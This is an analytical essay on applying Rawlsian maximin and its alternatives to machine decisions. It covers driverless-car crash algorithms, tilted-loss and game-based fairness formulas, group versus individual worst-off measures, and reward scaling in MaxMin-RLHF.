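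Considering other people did not make the car itself less safe under that limit. Its own risk was 0.029 with the ethical cost and 0.041 with the selfish one. But the selfish version was safer for the car under the loosest limit, and results varied so much between scenarios that small differences mean little. In a simpler version of the system with no memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost led to more risk for others than the selfish cost under the strictest limit, 0.213 compared with 0.158. A fair cost formula evidently protects people only if the car also learns to follow it. These comparisons also combined the three terms, so they do not isolate the effect of maximin.

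Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the driverless car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room, but the other driver does not know what it will do. They therefore estimated risk from both points of view and tested three planners in 683 scenarios. One minimised the car's own risk, one everyone else's, and one the average of the two.

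Compared with the selfish planner, the averaging planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that considered only other people did worst overall, because it put its own car in considerable danger. The other road users in these simulations didn't react to the car, and the researchers chose by hand how unpredictable it seemed to them. The results still suggest that a car can protect other people substantially without giving them absolute priority over its passengers.

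Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published comment objecting that some of the Munich planner's principles can oppose each other. That is true, but the planner needs weights only because its principles can conflict. The more serious difficulty is that the Munich formula mixes quantities of very different sizes, so changing one weight can have effects that are hard to predict.

### One formula from the average to the worst case

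Work on predictive models offers a simpler way to set the balance. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes training a model to minimise

(1/λ) × log of the mean of exp(λ × loss)

where the mean covers every person in the data and λ is a positive number. As λ approaches 0, the result approaches the average loss, which a utilitarian would minimise. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the largest loss, which minimax would minimise. (Tian Li and colleagues had earlier proposed the same formula, which they called tilted empirical risk minimisation.)

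Take two models that make predictions about four people. The first gives them losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and the second gives each of them 0.5. The average losses are 0.375 and 0.5, so a utilitarian picks the first model. The largest losses are 0.9 and 0.5, so minimax picks the second. Rigobon's formula always scores the second model at 0.5, because everyone's loss is the same, and its score for the first depends on λ:

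| λ | Mean of exp(λ × loss) | Score of the first model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3 × 1.492 + 6.050) / 4 = 2.631 | 0.484 | First |
| 3 | (3 × 1.822 + 14.880) / 4 = 5.087 | 0.542 | Second |

The choice changes at a λ of about 2.27.

The formula also gives a small reduction in one person's loss exp(λ × gap) times as much weight as the same reduction for someone with a lower loss, where the gap is the difference between their losses. In the first model the gap is 0.7, so a reduction for the worst-off person counts about 4 times as much when λ is 2 and about 8 times as much when λ is 3. Enough gains to other people can always outweigh a loss to the worst-off, but the gains needed rise steeply with λ.

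Adding the same amount to every loss does not change which model is chosen, but multiplying every loss by the same factor can. A designer who switches from fractions to percentages therefore has to divide λ by 100 to keep the same degree of priority. How much priority a λ of 3 gives depends on how the designer measures losses.

### An averaging chooser who dislikes risk

Rigobon links the formula to a relaxed version of the veil of ignorance. A person has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the data, as in Harsanyi's argument, but dislikes risk to a degree measured by λ. This person cares only about the average when λ is close to 0, and almost entirely about the worst position when λ is very large. Rawls had allowed that such a person's choices could come close to the difference principle.

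This gives designers a way to think about λ. Rigobon suggests a low value for decisions with small consequences and a high one for credit or criminal justice. But the argument treats concern for the worst-off as caution about one's own future, and Rawls was careful to keep the two separate. Someone who enjoys gambling can still think society should give priority to the badly off.

Most work on minimax fairness compares groups, while Rigobon applies the formula to individuals. Comparing groups protects the worst-off group but averages the outcomes within each group, so it can overlook a person who does badly in a group that does well. The individual version avoids this and needs no group labels. But it also gives great weight to anyone whose outcome is nearly impossible to predict or whose record contains a mistake, which is the problem Lahoti and colleagues tried to avoid.

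### What happened when λ rose

Rigobon trained models on five data sets with a range of λ values. The first experiments used logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Raising λ lowered the largest individual loss but raised the average loss on the COMPAS data and on the records of violent crime in American communities. On the other three data sets, which covered incomes, credit card defaults and a bank's marketing, the largest loss barely improved. The choice of λ made almost no difference to the credit card results.

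Protecting the worst-off individual may not protect the worst-off group. When Rigobon divided the COMPAS records by race, raising λ narrowed the gap between the average and largest group losses but increased both, leaving the worst-off group worse off. A designer therefore has to decide whether to prioritize individuals or groups before choosing how much priority to give them.

The conflict eased on the COMPAS data when Rigobon replaced logistic regression with more complex models, neural networks of one to four layers. The average individual loss barely changed, but the largest individual loss could be much lower for the same average. However, these losses were measured on the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that training losses are a poor guide to how well large networks perform on the worst group in new cases.

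High values of λ also have practical drawbacks. The guaranteed speed of training falls as λ rises, and Rigobon expects the resulting models to vary more between data samples, since a few extreme cases largely determine them. Intermediate values therefore have an advantage over minimax even for someone who cares a lot about the worst-off.

### Weakening the opponent behind the veil

Cousins reaches the middle ground by changing the original position. He treats it as a game in which one player, the Dæmon, designs a world and the other, the Angel, decides which inhabitant the Dæmon will become. Since the Angel always picks the worst position, the Dæmon's best strategy is maximin. Limiting the Angel's power produces rules milder than maximin.

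Suppose the Angel chooses each inhabitant's probability of being picked. If the rules fix those probabilities in advance, the Angel has no influence and the Dæmon maximises the average, weighted by the probabilities. If the rules set only a minimum probability for each person, the Angel gives all the remaining probability to whoever is worst off. With four people and a minimum of 0.2 each, the worst-off person's probability is 0.4. In the example with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, so the Dæmon prefers that world to one where everyone loses 0.5.

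Cousins proves that setting minimum probabilities always produces a weighted sum of the average and the worst outcome. Here the average has a weight of 0.8 and the worst outcome 0.2. The Dæmon would switch to equal losses if the weight on the average fell below about 0.76. This mixture is easier to explain than Rigobon's formula, because its one number is the weight on the worst outcome.

The two methods treat the second-worst person differently. In an example from Rigobon, three people have losses of either 0.5, 2.75 and 2.75, or 1, 2 and 3. Both sets average 2. Any mixture that gives the worst outcome some weight picks the first set, because its largest loss is smaller. Rigobon's formula with λ at 1 picks the second, because its second-largest loss is much lower and its largest is only slightly higher. That seems closer to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to everyone who is badly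 off, not just the worst off.

Cousins shows that another limit on the Angel has a similar effect. The Angel receives a list of probabilities and decides who gets which. It gives the largest to the worst-off person, the next largest to the second worst-off, and so on. This produces a rule that economists call a generalised Gini function. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the expected losses are about 2.38 for the first set and 2.33 for the second, so this rule also picks the second.

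The game can also justify extra weight without appealing to priority, because a designer may be unsure how large each group of users will be. Cousins lets the Angel choose any group sizes within a range around the designer's estimate. Suppose three groups make up an estimated 25%, 25% and 50% of users and have losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The expected loss is 0.35. If up to 10% of users might belong to the second group instead of the first, the worst-case expected loss rises to 0.39, and reducing the second group's loss becomes more important. A utilitarian could accept this precaution because it protects the average against a mistake about who the users are.

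### Welfare as a limit on accuracy

A designer can also require a minimum level of welfare and pick the most accurate model that meets it. Rigobon describes *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) as doing this, with a measure of welfare closely related to his own. In the four-person example, suppose accuracy means a low average loss and the requirement is a score of at most 0.52 from Rigobon's formula. With λ at 2, the first model passes with 0.484, and the designer picks it because its average loss is lower. With λ at 3, it fails with 0.542, and only the model with equal losses remains.

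Treating the worst outcome as a fixed constraint suits an organisation that already trains for accuracy and wants to add a safeguard, but it makes the position of the limit very important. A model just above the limit fails however accurate it is, and further improvements in welfare don't count once a model is just below it. Rigobon prefers to make welfare the goal, because designers then have to decide how much average performance they would give up for each improvement in the worst outcome. A constraint hides that decision, since it implies that no gain in the average could justify crossing the limit.

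## Whether a small disadvantage to one person should outweigh many lives

Leben's algorithm does not allow four lives to outweigh a slightly worse chance for one person, as a prioritarian design could. In Danaher's example, the car drives into four pedestrians, leaving each a 0.05 chance of survival, because swerving would leave its passenger a 0.01 chance. Geoff Keeling, a philosopher then at the University of Bristol, argued against the 2017 version of the algorithm in a chapter of Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, though not in defense of utilitarianism. He credits Leben with a rule that gives a verdict in every collision and needs no comparison of different people's well-being, but he objects that Rawls's arguments do not support the rule and that people in a crash would often have good reason to reject it.

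### What the choosers compare and what they know

Rawls's choosers use maximin to decide between principles for a whole society, whereas Leben's choosers compare the survival chances that each manoeuvre would give the people in one crash. Keeling argues that Rawls's reasons for using maximin do not carry over to Leben's case. The goods also differ, because survival is a primary good but a 5% chance of survival is only a chance of getting one, and it helps people carry out their plans only if they survive.

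Keeling also objects to hiding from Leben's choosers how many people face each chance of survival. Suppose the passenger and four pedestrians will all die if the car continues, but only the passenger will die if it swerves. The choosers know only that somebody is certain to die either way, so the 2017 algorithm picks at random, even though swerving saves four people and makes nobody worse off. Rawls hid facts that people could use to favour themselves, and the number of people affected is not such a fact. In Keeling's view, Leben gerrymandered the veil so that no rival rule could be used.

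The example does not work against Leben's book, where leximin breaks the tie and the car swerves. But the car then has to count the worst-off people, and the thick veil hid those numbers. Leben could answer that the choosers agree on a rule without knowing the numbers in any particular crash, and the car applies it later with full information. That would make his choosers more like Rawls's, who also pick principles rather than distributions. But Rawls's choosers know general facts about the world, including that crashes often endanger more people on one side than on the other.

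Rawls's three conditions for using maximin don't fit this kind of crash either. The choosers lack probabilities only because Leben hides the headcount from them. The minimum that maximin guarantees is far too low for them to be indifferent to gaining more, and the worst position under a utilitarian rule is not much worse. The two minimums in Danaher's example differ by four percentage points, which is not comparable to the kind of outcome Rawls worried about, such as a society that enslaves one class for the benefit of another.

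Some crashes better fit Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Suppose one manoeuvre gives each of 100 people a 0.95 chance of survival, while another leaves 99 of them unharmed and gives the last person a 0.01 chance. The first guarantees everyone a good chance, and the second includes a position a person could hardly accept. Rawls's reasoning gives maximin some support here, even though the rule picks the manoeuvre with 5 expected deaths over the one with 0.99.

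### A gamble that most passengers would take

Keeling's next example involves only one person. If the car swerves left, its passenger will certainly live, but with a lifelong debilitating injury. If it swerves right, the passenger has a 1% chance of dying and a 99% chance of escaping unharmed. Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival, so the car goes left. It would still go left if swerving right carried a one-in-a-million chance of death.

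This conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Take any three outcomes that a person ranks as best, middle and worst. According to the axiom, the person will prefer a gamble between the best and the worst to the middle outcome for certain, provided that the chance of the worst is small enough. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then for some probability ε above 0,

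(1 − ε)A + εC is better than B.

People who drive to the shops accept a minute risk of death for the sake of an errand. If the passenger values escaping unharmed at 1, the injury at 0.7 and death at 0, swerving right with a 1% chance of death is worth 0.99, and it remains the better choice until that chance reaches 30%. Leben's car would choose the injury however small the chance of death. Keeling concludes that passengers whose preferences follow the axioms could not rationally consent to the car's choice.

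The objection is sound, but it applies to how the algorithm scores injuries, not to maximin between people, because there is only one person. Keeling himself suggests calculating each person's expected utility first and then applying maximin to the results. Leben had already partly adopted this approach, since the police robot in his book counts an attacker as losing 10 points when it restrains him. But a designer would then need a scale to compare one person's broken spine with another person's risk of death, and Keeling saw avoiding such comparisons as one of the original algorithm's merits.

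### One percentage point against twenty injuries

The repair doesn't help with Keeling's case of twenty pedestrians. If the car swerves left, its passenger is certain to die and the pedestrians are unharmed. If it swerves right, the passenger has a 1% chance of survival and all twenty pedestrians suffer lifelong debilitating injuries. Under maximin, the car swerves right however many pedestrians there are, because a 1% chance of survival is better than none.

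Leben replied to cases like this in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, saying that they were unlikely and that he would rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the person who dies. Keeling answers that the rarity of such crashes does not help the pedestrians when one happens. A twenty-first pedestrian could also complain that her presence made no difference to the decision. Keeling too would rather lose a limb than die, but he does not conclude that it would be right to take a limb from everyone on the planet to prevent one death. Leben's reply also misdescribes the choice. The passenger will almost certainly die either way, so the pedestrians would be injured to raise a stranger's chance of survival by one percentage point.

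A defender of maximin can appeal to the separateness of persons. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss for a larger gain. In the one-passenger example, the person who takes the risk also stands to benefit. When the losses and gains go to different people, nobody experiences the total. Each of the twenty pedestrians loses less than a person who dies, and on this view their losses do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers.

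That is a good reason to compare people one at a time, but such comparisons need not lead to maximin. A designer could compare how much each person has at stake instead of how badly off each would end up. The passenger has 0.01 at stake, and each pedestrian has 0.3 if the injury is again valued at 0.7. The car should then swerve left to spare even one pedestrian. This rule is minimax regret applied to people, and it respects their separateness as fully as maximin does. But in Danaher's example, the passenger has 0.98 at stake and each of the four pedestrians has 0.94, so a rule would have to give some weight to the number of people at risk to save the pedestrians.

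A car cannot estimate a person's chance of survival to within a few percentage points. According to Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, driverless cars will make sequences of decisions under uncertainty, involving several overlapping probability distributions. An engineer might therefore treat the lowest survival chances under two options as tied when they differ by less than, say, 0.03, and let leximin's tie-break favour the larger group.

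This can make the car's preferences circular. Suppose three manoeuvres would hit four people, two people and one person, leaving those hit with survival chances of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. Everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Hitting two ranks above hitting four, because 0.03 and 0.05 count as tied and fewer people are hit. Hitting one ranks above hitting two for the same reason. But hitting four ranks above hitting one, because 0.05 and 0.01 are too far apart to tie. Rounding every estimate to fixed steps avoids the circle, but then a tiny difference decides the case whenever an estimate lies near the edge of a step.

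### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

If a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or brake and kill four pedestrians, and these outcomes are certain, leximin favors swerving. With 1 for a person who lives and 0 for one who dies, swerving gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and braking gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The lowest values tie at 0, so leximin compares the second-lowest, which is 1 for swerving and 0 for braking. But if each pedestrian has even a one in a thousand chance of surviving the impact and the passenger has none, leximin favors braking and hitting the pedestrians, because the lowest value is then 0.001 for braking and 0 for swerving.

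The rule's choice changes because it compares people's prospects, meaning their chances before the crash. The alternative is to compare the possible outcomes, meaning who is alive and who is dead afterwards, and take into account how likely each one is. The two approaches differ most when a small risk falls on many people. Suppose one option gives a single person a 2% chance of dying and another gives each of 1,000 people a 1% chance. Maximin applied to prospects picks the second, because everyone then has at least a 99% chance of survival, compared with 98% for the person at risk under the first. But the second option would kill ten people on average, while the first would kill an average of one person in every fifty such cases.

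Judging outcomes can still fail to save the larger group. One method scores an outcome by its worst-off person, giving 1 if everyone lives and 0 if anyone dies, so the average score is the chance that everyone lives. In Danaher's example, if each person's survival is independent of the others', that chance is 0.99 × 0.05⁴, about 0.000006, for braking and 0.01 × 0.99⁴, about 0.0096, for swerving, so the car swerves. But if the four pedestrians will live or die together, the chances are about 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so the car brakes. Maximin still ignores how many people die, and only a rule that scores one death as better than four reliably saves the larger group.

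Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) sets out a standard model that could include such a score. The designer lists the possible states of the world, such as one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she doesn't. Each manoeuvre leads to some outcome in each state. The car gives every outcome a moral value, multiplies it by the probability of the corresponding state, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest sum. Cases with certain outcomes help to settle the values before probabilities are added. Under this model, anyone who thinks (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) is much better than (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) should make the car swerve when those are by far the most likely results. A slight change in probability changes the sum only slightly.

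Leben's defenders have a serious reason for preferring prospects, which is that they take fair chances into account. If two people need the only dose of a drug, one will die whether the doctor tosses a coin or gives it to a friend, but only the coin toss gives both of them a chance. (Keeling's model can recognise the difference, because he allows an outcome's value to depend on how it came about.)

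But if fair chances are what matter, Leben's car should use lotteries more often. Keeling describes a crash in which swerving left gives Anne no chance of survival and Bob a 0.7 chance, while swerving right gives Anne 0.6 and Bob 0.01. Leben's car swerves right. If it instead swerved left with probability x, Anne's chance would be 0.6(1 − x) and Bob's would be 0.7x + 0.01(1 − x). These are equal when x is about 0.457, which gives each person a chance of about 0.326. Keeling calls this rule "greatest equal chances". By maximin's own standard, it is far better than Leben's choice, which leaves Bob with a chance of 0.01.

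In Danaher's crash, this lottery would make the car brake with probability 0.51 and swerve with probability 0.49, giving all five people a 0.51 chance of surviving. Exchanging the two low survival chances would lower the probability of braking only to 0.49, so the four-point difference between them would no longer decide the whole case. But the lottery would be the same for forty pedestrians as for four, so it does not answer the complaint of Keeling's twenty-first pedestrian.

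It also requires the car to stick to the result. Once the draw has come out left, Anne's chance is 0, and applying maximin again would send the car right. So the designer has to decide whether to assess people's prospects just before the manoeuvre, before the draw, or before anybody sets off.

### Other fair agreements and the rules they produce

Maximin can become harm minimisation if it is applied to people's prospects before anybody sets off. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reached that rule by reasoning very similar to Leben's. They imagined drivers who choose their own cars' settings. Each driver is safer in a car that puts its occupants' safety above everything else, whatever the others choose, so everyone chooses that setting and is in more danger than if all cars minimised total harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that one setting should be mandatory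 for everyone. Since people can't know which position they will be in during a future crash, they should treat every position as equally likely and pick the rule that gives them the best chance of escaping harm.

In Danaher's crash, a person who is equally likely to be any of the five has a 0.24 chance of survival if the car brakes and 0.79 if it swerves. Harsanyi's reasoning therefore favours swerving, but so does maximin, because everybody now has the same prospect and raising the lowest one means raising the average. This is also a problem for Leben's argument from cooperation. No manoeuvre benefits everyone once a crash has begun, but a rule agreed in advance could benefit everyone compared with a road where each car puts its own occupants first. If people share the risks equally, harm minimisation is the rule that benefits them most.

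Road users don't share the risks equally. Someone who never travels by car will always be outside the car in a crash, and would do better under a rule that always protects pedestrians. So people are only partly ignorant of their future position in traffic, though Gogoll and Müller treat that ignorance as a plain fact. To give everyone equal chances, Gogoll and Müller need something like Rawls's veil, and then they have to answer his objection that nothing the choosers know supports assigning equal probabilities.

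Choosers who wanted the number of people on each side to influence the decision but not determine it might agree on another lottery, in which the car picks one person at random and does what is best for that person. Four of the five people in Danaher's crash would be better off if the car swerved, so it would swerve with probability 0.8. The four rules distribute the risk very differently.

| Rule | Probability of braking | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
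|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, applied to prospects in the crash | 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Greatest equal chances | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.45 |
| One person picked at random | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Harm minimisation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

People could defend any of these as the product of a fair agreement. Which one the choosers would agree to depends on whether they know the numbers, whether they assume equal odds, whether the car may draw lots, and when their prospects count. Fairness alone does not settle all of these questions, so Keeling is right that Leben needs an argument for maximin that is independent of the idea of a fair bargain.

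Harm minimisation also has shocking results, as Leben's defenders can fairly point out. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a survival lottery, in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever that person's organs would save two or more others. Everyone's chance of living to old age improves, so self-interested choosers with equal odds should accept the lottery. By the same reasoning, a car that minimises harm would drive into a café to kill one customer instead of two people on the road. Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. The car could brake, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd, but few people would think it morally required to accelerate.

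These examples don't favour maximin. If the deaths were certain, leximin would also require killing the café customer and the motorcyclist, because fewer people would end up at 0. With estimated chances, it would send the car into the café whenever the customer was slightly more likely to survive than the people on the road. Both rules use only a list of people and their chances, which doesn't record who was already in danger.

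Leben thinks a designer should resist adding such distinctions one by one, because a robot built as "a sampler platter of various moral intuitions" would lack any governing principle. But a rule can be consistent without being simple. For example, a car could minimise harm among people already in danger and never steer towards anyone else. The designer would then have to define "already in danger". The definition might cover everyone the car would hit if it did nothing, following Philippa Foot's distinction between harming people and failing to help them. Or it might cover everyone who has knowingly entered traffic, following Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that people's claims depend on what they have accepted and what others have promised them. The first definition protects a pedestrian crossing safely in the next lane, but the second might not.

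Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, considers how someone who would divert a runaway trolley might still justify a rule that cars should not swerve in an apparently similar case. Self-interested choosers with equal odds of being in any position would reject the rule if they cared only about staying alive, since more people would die under it overall. They might accept it if they also wanted some places, such as a pavement or a café, where no car would be programmed to hit them.

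## Who counts as worst off, and how a machine can measure it

A crash algorithm starts with a list of people and each person's chance of survival, but most machines have no such list. Before anyone can use maximin to choose between two lending models or two chatbots, somebody has to decide whose outcomes to compare, what to measure and over what period. Each of these decisions can change which option maximin selects.

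### People or groups

Maximin applied to groups works like a utilitarian rule within each group, because it compares only group averages. Suppose half the members of group 1 have a score of 1 and half have 15, while everyone in group 2 has 6. The averages are 8 and 6, so maximin helps group 2, although the people who fare worst are all in group 1. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) object that researchers such as Martinez and colleagues replace individuals with groups without giving a moral reason.

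Rawls also compared groups, and described the worst-off class through a "representative man". But his groups were mostly economic positions, and he compared their prospects over a whole life. An error rate for older women on one kind of prediction is a much narrower measure, and it applies to a group defined by age and sex.

Hertweck and colleagues think that group comparisons serve a different purpose from a theory of distributive justice. The theory describes who should get what, usually person by person. Real systems fall short of it, and a group comparison tests whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. In their example, six people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 an hour. In one version, members of groups A and B alternate from the lowest wage to the highest. In the other, the three members of B earn 10, 20 and 30. Maximin and leximin rate the two versions as equally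 good because the wages are the same, but the second suggests that something is holding group B back. A designer could detect this by checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%.

This argument assumes that no real system fully meets a pattern such as equality or maximin. That is easy to check for equality, since anyone can see whether wages differ. Maximin is harder to check, because the wages alone don't show whether the lowest could have been higher. Whether a model satisfies maximin also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. If these are the models that a bank could actually train, a flawed model can satisfy maximin completely, as long as no other has a better minimum. If they include a perfect model, no real model will satisfy it. Even in the first case, a developer can rarely search every possible model, so they can show that one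 model has a better minimum than another, but hardly ever that it has the best minimum possible.

### Redrawing the groups

Changing the groups can change who is worst off. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women, in a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every black woman. The example concerns equal approval rates, but minimax has the same weakness. The table gives the errors of two models on four groups of equal size and on the larger groups these form.

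| Group | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Younger women | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Older men | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Younger men | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| All women | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| All men | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All older people | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All younger people | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both models have an overall error of 0.20. If the designer groups people by sex, the highest group error is 0.30 under P and 0.22 under Q, so minimax picks Q. If the designer groups them by age, the highest errors are 0.20 under P and 0.30 under Q, so minimax picks P. It also picks P when the designer uses all four combinations of sex and age. A designer who chooses Q to protect women leaves older women worse off than they would be under P, but the average error for women doesn't show this because younger women's gains offset the loss.

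Smaller groups reveal more, but the designer has to limit which groups count. Kearns and colleagues point out that if every set of people counts as a group, one of the groups is the set of people the model got wrong. That group's error is 100% under any imperfect model, so minimax could not rank one imperfect model above another. They therefore count only groups that a fairly simple formula can pick out from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. Even then there may be too many groups to check one by one, and they prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods still worked on real crime data with 18 protected attributes.

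Philosophers disagree about the group labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes some who test fairness rules on artificial groups, such as the people in room A and the people in room B. Others reply that a group matters because of its history and social position. Some of them also hold that, in an unequal society, having features such as a low income is part of belonging to a racial group. On that view, a designer who compares only black and white applicants with the same income leaves part of the disadvantage out of the comparison.

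### Serving every group at once

A designer can avoid choosing between groupings by using a predictor that does nearly as well on every group in a large collection of overlapping groups as the best single model for that group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies such predictors. In the example above, the predictor could combine the two models, using Q for younger women and P for everyone else, which gives errors of 0.30, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.10. Its highest error is then no higher than P's or Q's, whether the designer groups people by sex, age or both. If a computer can put the inputs in order, Okoroafor's algorithm can also give identical applicants identical answers, whereas MinimaxFair picks among its models at random.

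This is the best reply to the problem of redrawn groups, because predictions can become more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for another. But it takes more data when groups are small. For a fixed margin of error within every group, the number of examples the general algorithm needs grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share, so halving that share quadruples the data. If each person belongs to only a limited number of groups and a program can list them, a second algorithm needs only about twice as much data when the share is halved.

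The predictor also needs data on which groups a person belongs to, or a way to infer them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on race and religion, and that American lenders have to ensure fairness without collecting or using applicants' race, religion or sex. Developers can guess group membership from related information, but a poor guess can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is.

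Wang and colleagues also define Rawlsian fairness as the smallest variance between the groups' average outcomes, which is a rule of equality rather than Rawls's maximin rule. It carries the same risk of levelling down.

### The worst-off person may be a wrong record

Methods that don't use group labels focus instead on the worst-served share of individuals. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that this protects groups nobody has named. If the average error over the worst-served tenth of people is 0.40, no group that makes up at least a tenth of the population can have a higher average error, whatever its members have in common.

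The guarantee is often uninformative for yes-or-no predictions. If a model is wrong about 20% of people, it is wrong about everyone in its worst-served tenth, so their error is 1. Every model that is wrong about at least 10% of people gets this same score, so the measure cannot distinguish between them. Hertweck and colleagues propose judging maximin by the worst-off 5%, so that one unusual person does not decide the result. This works well for wages and other outcomes that vary by degree, but with yes-or-no errors it cannot distinguish between models that are wrong about at least 5% of people.

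Protecting the single worst-off individual has stranger effects. Suppose ten borrowers with identical records all repaid, but a clerk recorded one of them as a defaulter. A model has to give all ten the same probability of repayment, and its error for each is the distance from the recorded outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. A prediction of 1 gives the lowest average error, 0.1. Minimax over individuals picks 0.5, because that reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. The clerk's mistake therefore lowers the prediction for the nine correctly recorded borrowers from 1 to 0.5. The result would be the same if the tenth borrower really had defaulted, or if five of them had, since minimax ignores how many borrowers have each outcome.

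Zhai and colleagues found a similar effect in the COMPAS data. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records using ordinary training and two methods that concentrate on the worst cases. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that ordinary models had fitted worst, both methods became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, performance fell slightly with ordinary training and sharply with the other two methods.

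Their remedy is to set aside the small share of examples with the largest errors at each step of training, then concentrate on the worst of the rest. This made training steadier and more accurate on the original data. It would also solve the case of the ten borrowers, because the wrong record would be set aside. But a large error can mean either that a record is wrong or that a person is unusual. In Barsotti and Koçer's example, one borrower repaid despite resembling people who had defaulted. The filter could remove someone like that, whom the Rawlsian rule was supposed to help. Group labels reduce this risk because one bad record hardly changes the average of a large group, which is a practical reason to compare groups even if individuals are what matter morally.

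### What the number measures

Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, partly to avoid comparing how satisfied they were. Machine designers use numbers their software can calculate. Of these, the chance of survival is closest to a primary good, though it leaves out injuries.

Prediction error is a much less direct measure of how badly off people are, because an error can help or harm the person it concerns. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 20% of group A and wrongly lends to 20% of group B. The groups have the same error rate, but people in A lose loans they would have repaid, while people in B get money and perhaps a debt they cannot manage. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about predictions of reoffending. Wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend can put them in jail if a judge uses the prediction to refuse bail, but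 it may help them if an agency uses it to offer support. An excessive bail payment also does more harm to someone who is already poor.

The worst-off group can change with the type of error. At every step of training, *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) identifies the group whose sick members get the lowest predicted chance of disease, and so are most at risk of a missed diagnosis. It also identifies the group whose healthy members get the highest predicted chance, and so are most at risk of a false alarm. Pricing raises a similar problem. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes two Rawlsian rules for a seller, one that lowers the highest price charged to any group and one that raises the lowest demand. A rich group might pay the highest price and still buy the most, and then the first rule would help the rich.

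*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies maximin to each group's expected utility, meaning the average value of the decisions to the people affected, rather than to raw error rates. Expected utility is closer to what Rawls cared about. To use it, the designer has to put a value on a wrongly refused loan and on a loan the borrower can't repay, and decide whether those values are the same for everyone.

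### Why rewards do not share a scale

MaxMin-RLHF has to compare rewards between groups, but the rewards come from people's choices between answers, which don't put different groups on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so, as Gölz and colleagues note, the fitted rewards are unique only up to an added constant.

In the next table, group A prefers detailed answers and group B prefers brief ones. The first row gives the rewards as a developer happened to fit them, and the other rows differ only in group B's scale.

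| Group B's scale | Detailed answer: A, B | Brief answer: A, B | Lowest for detailed | Lowest for brief | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first fitted | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | Brief |
| 2 added | 4, 3 | 2, 5 | 3 | 2 | Detailed |
| Multiplied by 3 | 4, 3 | 2, 9 | 3 | 2 | Detailed |

Group B prefers the brief answer in every row but gets it only in the first. If the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often, the average rewards in the first row are 3 for A and 2 for B, so MaxMin-RLHF begins by training for B. Either change raises B's average above A's, to 4 or 6, so the method begins by training for A.

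Adding 2 to B's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, so no amount of comparison data could show which of the first two rows is right. Multiplying them by 3 means members of B would pick the brief answer 99.8% of the time instead of 88%, and a developer could check which figure fits. But this determines the scale only if both groups' choices reflect how much they care equally well. People who read the answers carelessly choose less consistently, which shrinks the differences between their fitted rewards even if they care just as much. Gölz and colleagues get a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy and that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

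Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add one fixed constant to every group's rewards and warn that a different constant can change which policy is best. The warning applies to Nash welfare, another rule they study, which multiplies the groups' rewards together, but not to maximin, because a shared constant raises every group's reward equally. Using maximin still requires assuming that the constant is the same for every group, which comparisons within groups can't test.

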